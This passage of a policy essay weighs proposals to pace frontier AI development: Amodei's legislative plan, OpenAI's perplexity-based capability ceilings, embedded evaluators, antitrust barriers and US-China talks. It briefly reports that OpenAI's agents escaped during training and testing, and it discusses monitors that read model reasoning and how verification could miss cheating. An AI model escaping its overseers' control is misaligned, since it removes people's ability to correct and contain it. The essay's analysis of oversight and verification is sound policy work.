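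Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that the assessments and tests would constrain developers much, because a company could write a report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. If a company that favours regulation can do this, a hostile one could do much worse. The power to block a model matters more than the paperwork, and its value depends on whether the agency can judge a model without relying on the developer's account.

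### OpenAI's evolving limits

On the same day, Altman and Brockman published a proposal for developers to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, since even a perfectly aligned system might escape control if people could no longer understand it. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

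Amodei wants the law to decide, while OpenAI relies on agreement between developers and gives governments no particular role. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

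They do propose a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued on 22 November for perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*.

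A lower score means better prediction. The table's third column converts each score into the typical (geometric average) probability that the model gave to the right token, assuming the usual natural logarithms. The scores come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), except for Microsoft's, which is from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

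| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki wants a ceiling before the next range because small changes in the score can accompany large changes in what a model can do. Developers would agree not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone might be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Reuters noted that he did not say exactly what the milestone was, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry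 AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). He thinks time is short, because AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027.

Perplexity has a serious weakness as a limit because it measures pretraining and misses most of what a developer adds afterwards, such as the ability to reason step by step. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same score on OpenAI's own graph, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart and the later model is far more capable. A ceiling just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years. If a ceiling did constrain developers, they would have a reason to put more effort into the training that perplexity misses.

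Scores are also hard to compare across companies. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, so that the top of the fraction above is 200 for both. If one model divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests dividing by bytes instead, which gives both models about 0.29 bits per byte. But the companies would still need to use the same test passages. OpenAI's come from its internal code, which outsiders can't inspect. Microsoft could produce a comparable score only because OpenAI gave it access to those passages and the two companies divide text in the same way.

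Pachocki acknowledged most of these problems and proposed combining perplexity with other measurements. Amodei welcomed the proposal as a step towards a common measure. Perplexity is a reasonable warning sign for one route to greater capability, but a limit would also require testing finished models.

### How anyone would know

A common limit answers the leadership claim only if each developer can see that the others are keeping to it. OpenAI says it now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. From outside, people can estimate how much electricity a data centre uses, but this won't tell them whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Embedded evaluators could see more, and what they would look for depends on the limit:

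| Limit | What evaluators could check | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before training | Records of jobs and chip use | A run in a data centre they can't enter, or one split into smaller experiments |
| Wait before a model helps with research | Logs of who used it and for what | Capability work that staff describe as safety work |
| Ceiling on capability | Scores on a shared set of tests | Gains that the tests don't measure |
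| Required safeguards | Incidents, monitoring records and interviews with staff | Information the company withholds as a trade secret |

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. He wants evaluators to examine the training process as well as finished models, which matters because OpenAI's agents escaped during training and testing, before any release. But bank supervisors have legal authority, while the first embedded evaluators depend on the companies' permission. Mowshowitz says that companies are giving them useful access, but less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Anthropic's redaction of much of METR's evidence is consistent with his account.

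An honest evaluator inside one company can't settle a dispute about rivals either. METR could confirm that Anthropic had waited 14 days and still not know what xAI was doing. Evaluators would need similar access at every frontier developer and a way to report violations without revealing a company's methods. They would also need to notice violations quickly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep pacing in the middle range of risk only if they can detect cheating quickly.

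### Why an agreement may be illegal

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade in the United States. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, including those that fix prices or restrict output. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harms. An agreement to train weaker models, or to release them later, looks much like a restriction on output. Customers would wait longer for better products while the companies saved on research.

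Good intentions may not protect developers from antitrust law if they agree to slow down together. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and a settlement barred such agreements. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to weigh whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in its favour. Developers who defended an agreement to compete less by arguing that competition makes AI unsafe would be making a very similar argument.

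A developer may slow down on its own, and it may lobby for a law that binds its competitors. The letter and the essays therefore carry little legal risk, whereas a private understanding between Altman and Amodei about next year's training runs would carry a great deal. Safety standards fall somewhere in between, since courts often allow competitors to set standards that improve a product. Lawyers have several ways to make more coordination possible:

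- Congress can set the limits itself, so that companies obey a law and need no agreement, or it can exempt a defined kind of agreement.
- Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and companies that follow one gain a defence against antitrust claims.
- The Justice Department can review a plan in advance and state whether it intends to sue. Its letter does not stop private plaintiffs.
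- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees joint research projects and standards bodies the rule of reason, and limits the damages they can face if they notify the government. It doesn't cover most restrictions on what members research separately.

Companies can use the last of these simply by filing with the government, but it suits joint safety research much better than a slowdown. The others depend on Congress or the administration. Antitrust law is therefore a good explanation of why developers have not signed an agreement on the pace of development, though it does not explain why any one of them declines to take a precaution alone.

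### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Beijing called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the next exchange was due by November. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other. But it is a way to exchange information, and setting it up didn't commit either government to limit training or allow inspectors into its data centres.

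The missile agreement that Anthropic had in mind shows how much further a real limit would have to go. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles, and each could station inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The inspectors looked for objects of known size, whereas a training run produces a file that staff can copy and that never has to pass through a gate. The treaty also ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* accuses Anthropic of understating the barriers to controlling self-improving AI, and verification between hostile states is surely among the highest.

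Amodei's answer is to keep export controls in place while the talks go on, and he backs three bills on the subject. He argues that if American developers lead by several months and Chinese ones lack chips, the Americans would have time to take reasonable precautions before China agrees to anything. Chinese commentators read the same policy as an attempt to hold China back. The state newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, called Amodei's first essay an effort to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". That is propaganda, but a proposal that slows everyone and also denies China chips would lock in the American lead, so China has little reason to accept it without getting something in return.

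### Those who want no limits, and those who want a ban

Trump rejected the slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto. If second place were worth nothing, racing would be more attractive, as it is in the models of races. But the plan he rejected keeps export controls and asks China to slow down too, so he would need to show that it would make the United States lose its lead. His refusal matters more than his argument because the second and third steps need his government's help.

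Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If companies hold back dangerous models without a common rule, the strong version of the leadership claim is false and the case for binding everyone is weaker. Delays by Anthropic and OpenAI are evidence that some companies do this, but they don't show that every company would delay for long enough, or that a company would wait when its rival was about to launch something better.

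Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, argues that limits would entrench the largest firms. He says incumbents with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out competitors, and that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. Fixed costs such as audits and evaluators do burden small companies more. But a limit on the frontier holds back the leaders and gives followers time to catch up. Legislators could exempt developers that are far from the frontier, though a start-up would then face the full cost just as it was about to challenge the leaders. OpenAI says it wants standards that apply evenly and allow different technical approaches. Le Pogam's objection is strongest against rules that specify a method only the incumbents use, or a test set only one of them owns.

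Other critics think pacing is far too weak. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," wrote Representative Casar after Amodei's second essay. A waiting period only delays each step towards superintelligence. Even if the safety problem turned out to be unsolvable, a developer could wait 90 days and take the next step. In Amodei's plan, only the safety thresholds could stop the developer. OpenAI's ceiling could also hold indefinitely if monitoring never improved. So the dispute with supporters of a ban is partly about where the first limit lies, who can lift it and on what evidence. Amodei and OpenAI have left most of that open, so critics have good reason to suspect that the limits would not hold once they became expensive.

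### What a developer owes in the meantime

Shared limits may be years away, and developers have given different answers about what they should do until then. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. He describes Anthropic's voluntary measures, including its delayed training run, as first steps towards the law he proposes. OpenAI points to its September pause, which it says came "at a real competitive cost", and to its call for shared rules. Both companies thus accept that they should take some precautions now, but neither accepts that it must adopt on its own every measure it asks of the industry.

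According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the company's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers may have insisted on the sentence, since investors could sue over a forecast that proved wrong, but it's still hard to reconcile with the urgency of the essays. Someone who believes that AI is advancing faster than safety work can consistently keep developing it while asking for a law, but should be able to say which parts of the law would be pointless to follow unless rivals did too.

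Risk assessments, embedded evaluators and a published measure of progress are useful even if no rival adopts them, and rivals have copied some of these measures. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, and Microsoft published a perplexity score soon after OpenAI did. These steps required little sacrifice, so they don't show that a rival would match a long pause. But if only one developer observed a ceiling on capability, it could lose its lead while others kept advancing the frontier, though in Gan's model even one developer's slowdown reduces the total risk.

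Mowshowitz would settle for hearing whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, which Scott Alexander had also asked him. Amodei rejects a pause because of AI's benefits, because he believes AI can be safe, and because he fears authoritarian states would build it first. Only the last reason is about rivals. If he would refuse even a pause that every relevant party joined, competition is not what keeps Anthropic from pausing. Mowshowitz has also called on Anthropic to publish its perplexity scores or explain why it can't, though he concedes that the rules on share sales may prevent it from doing so before 14 December.
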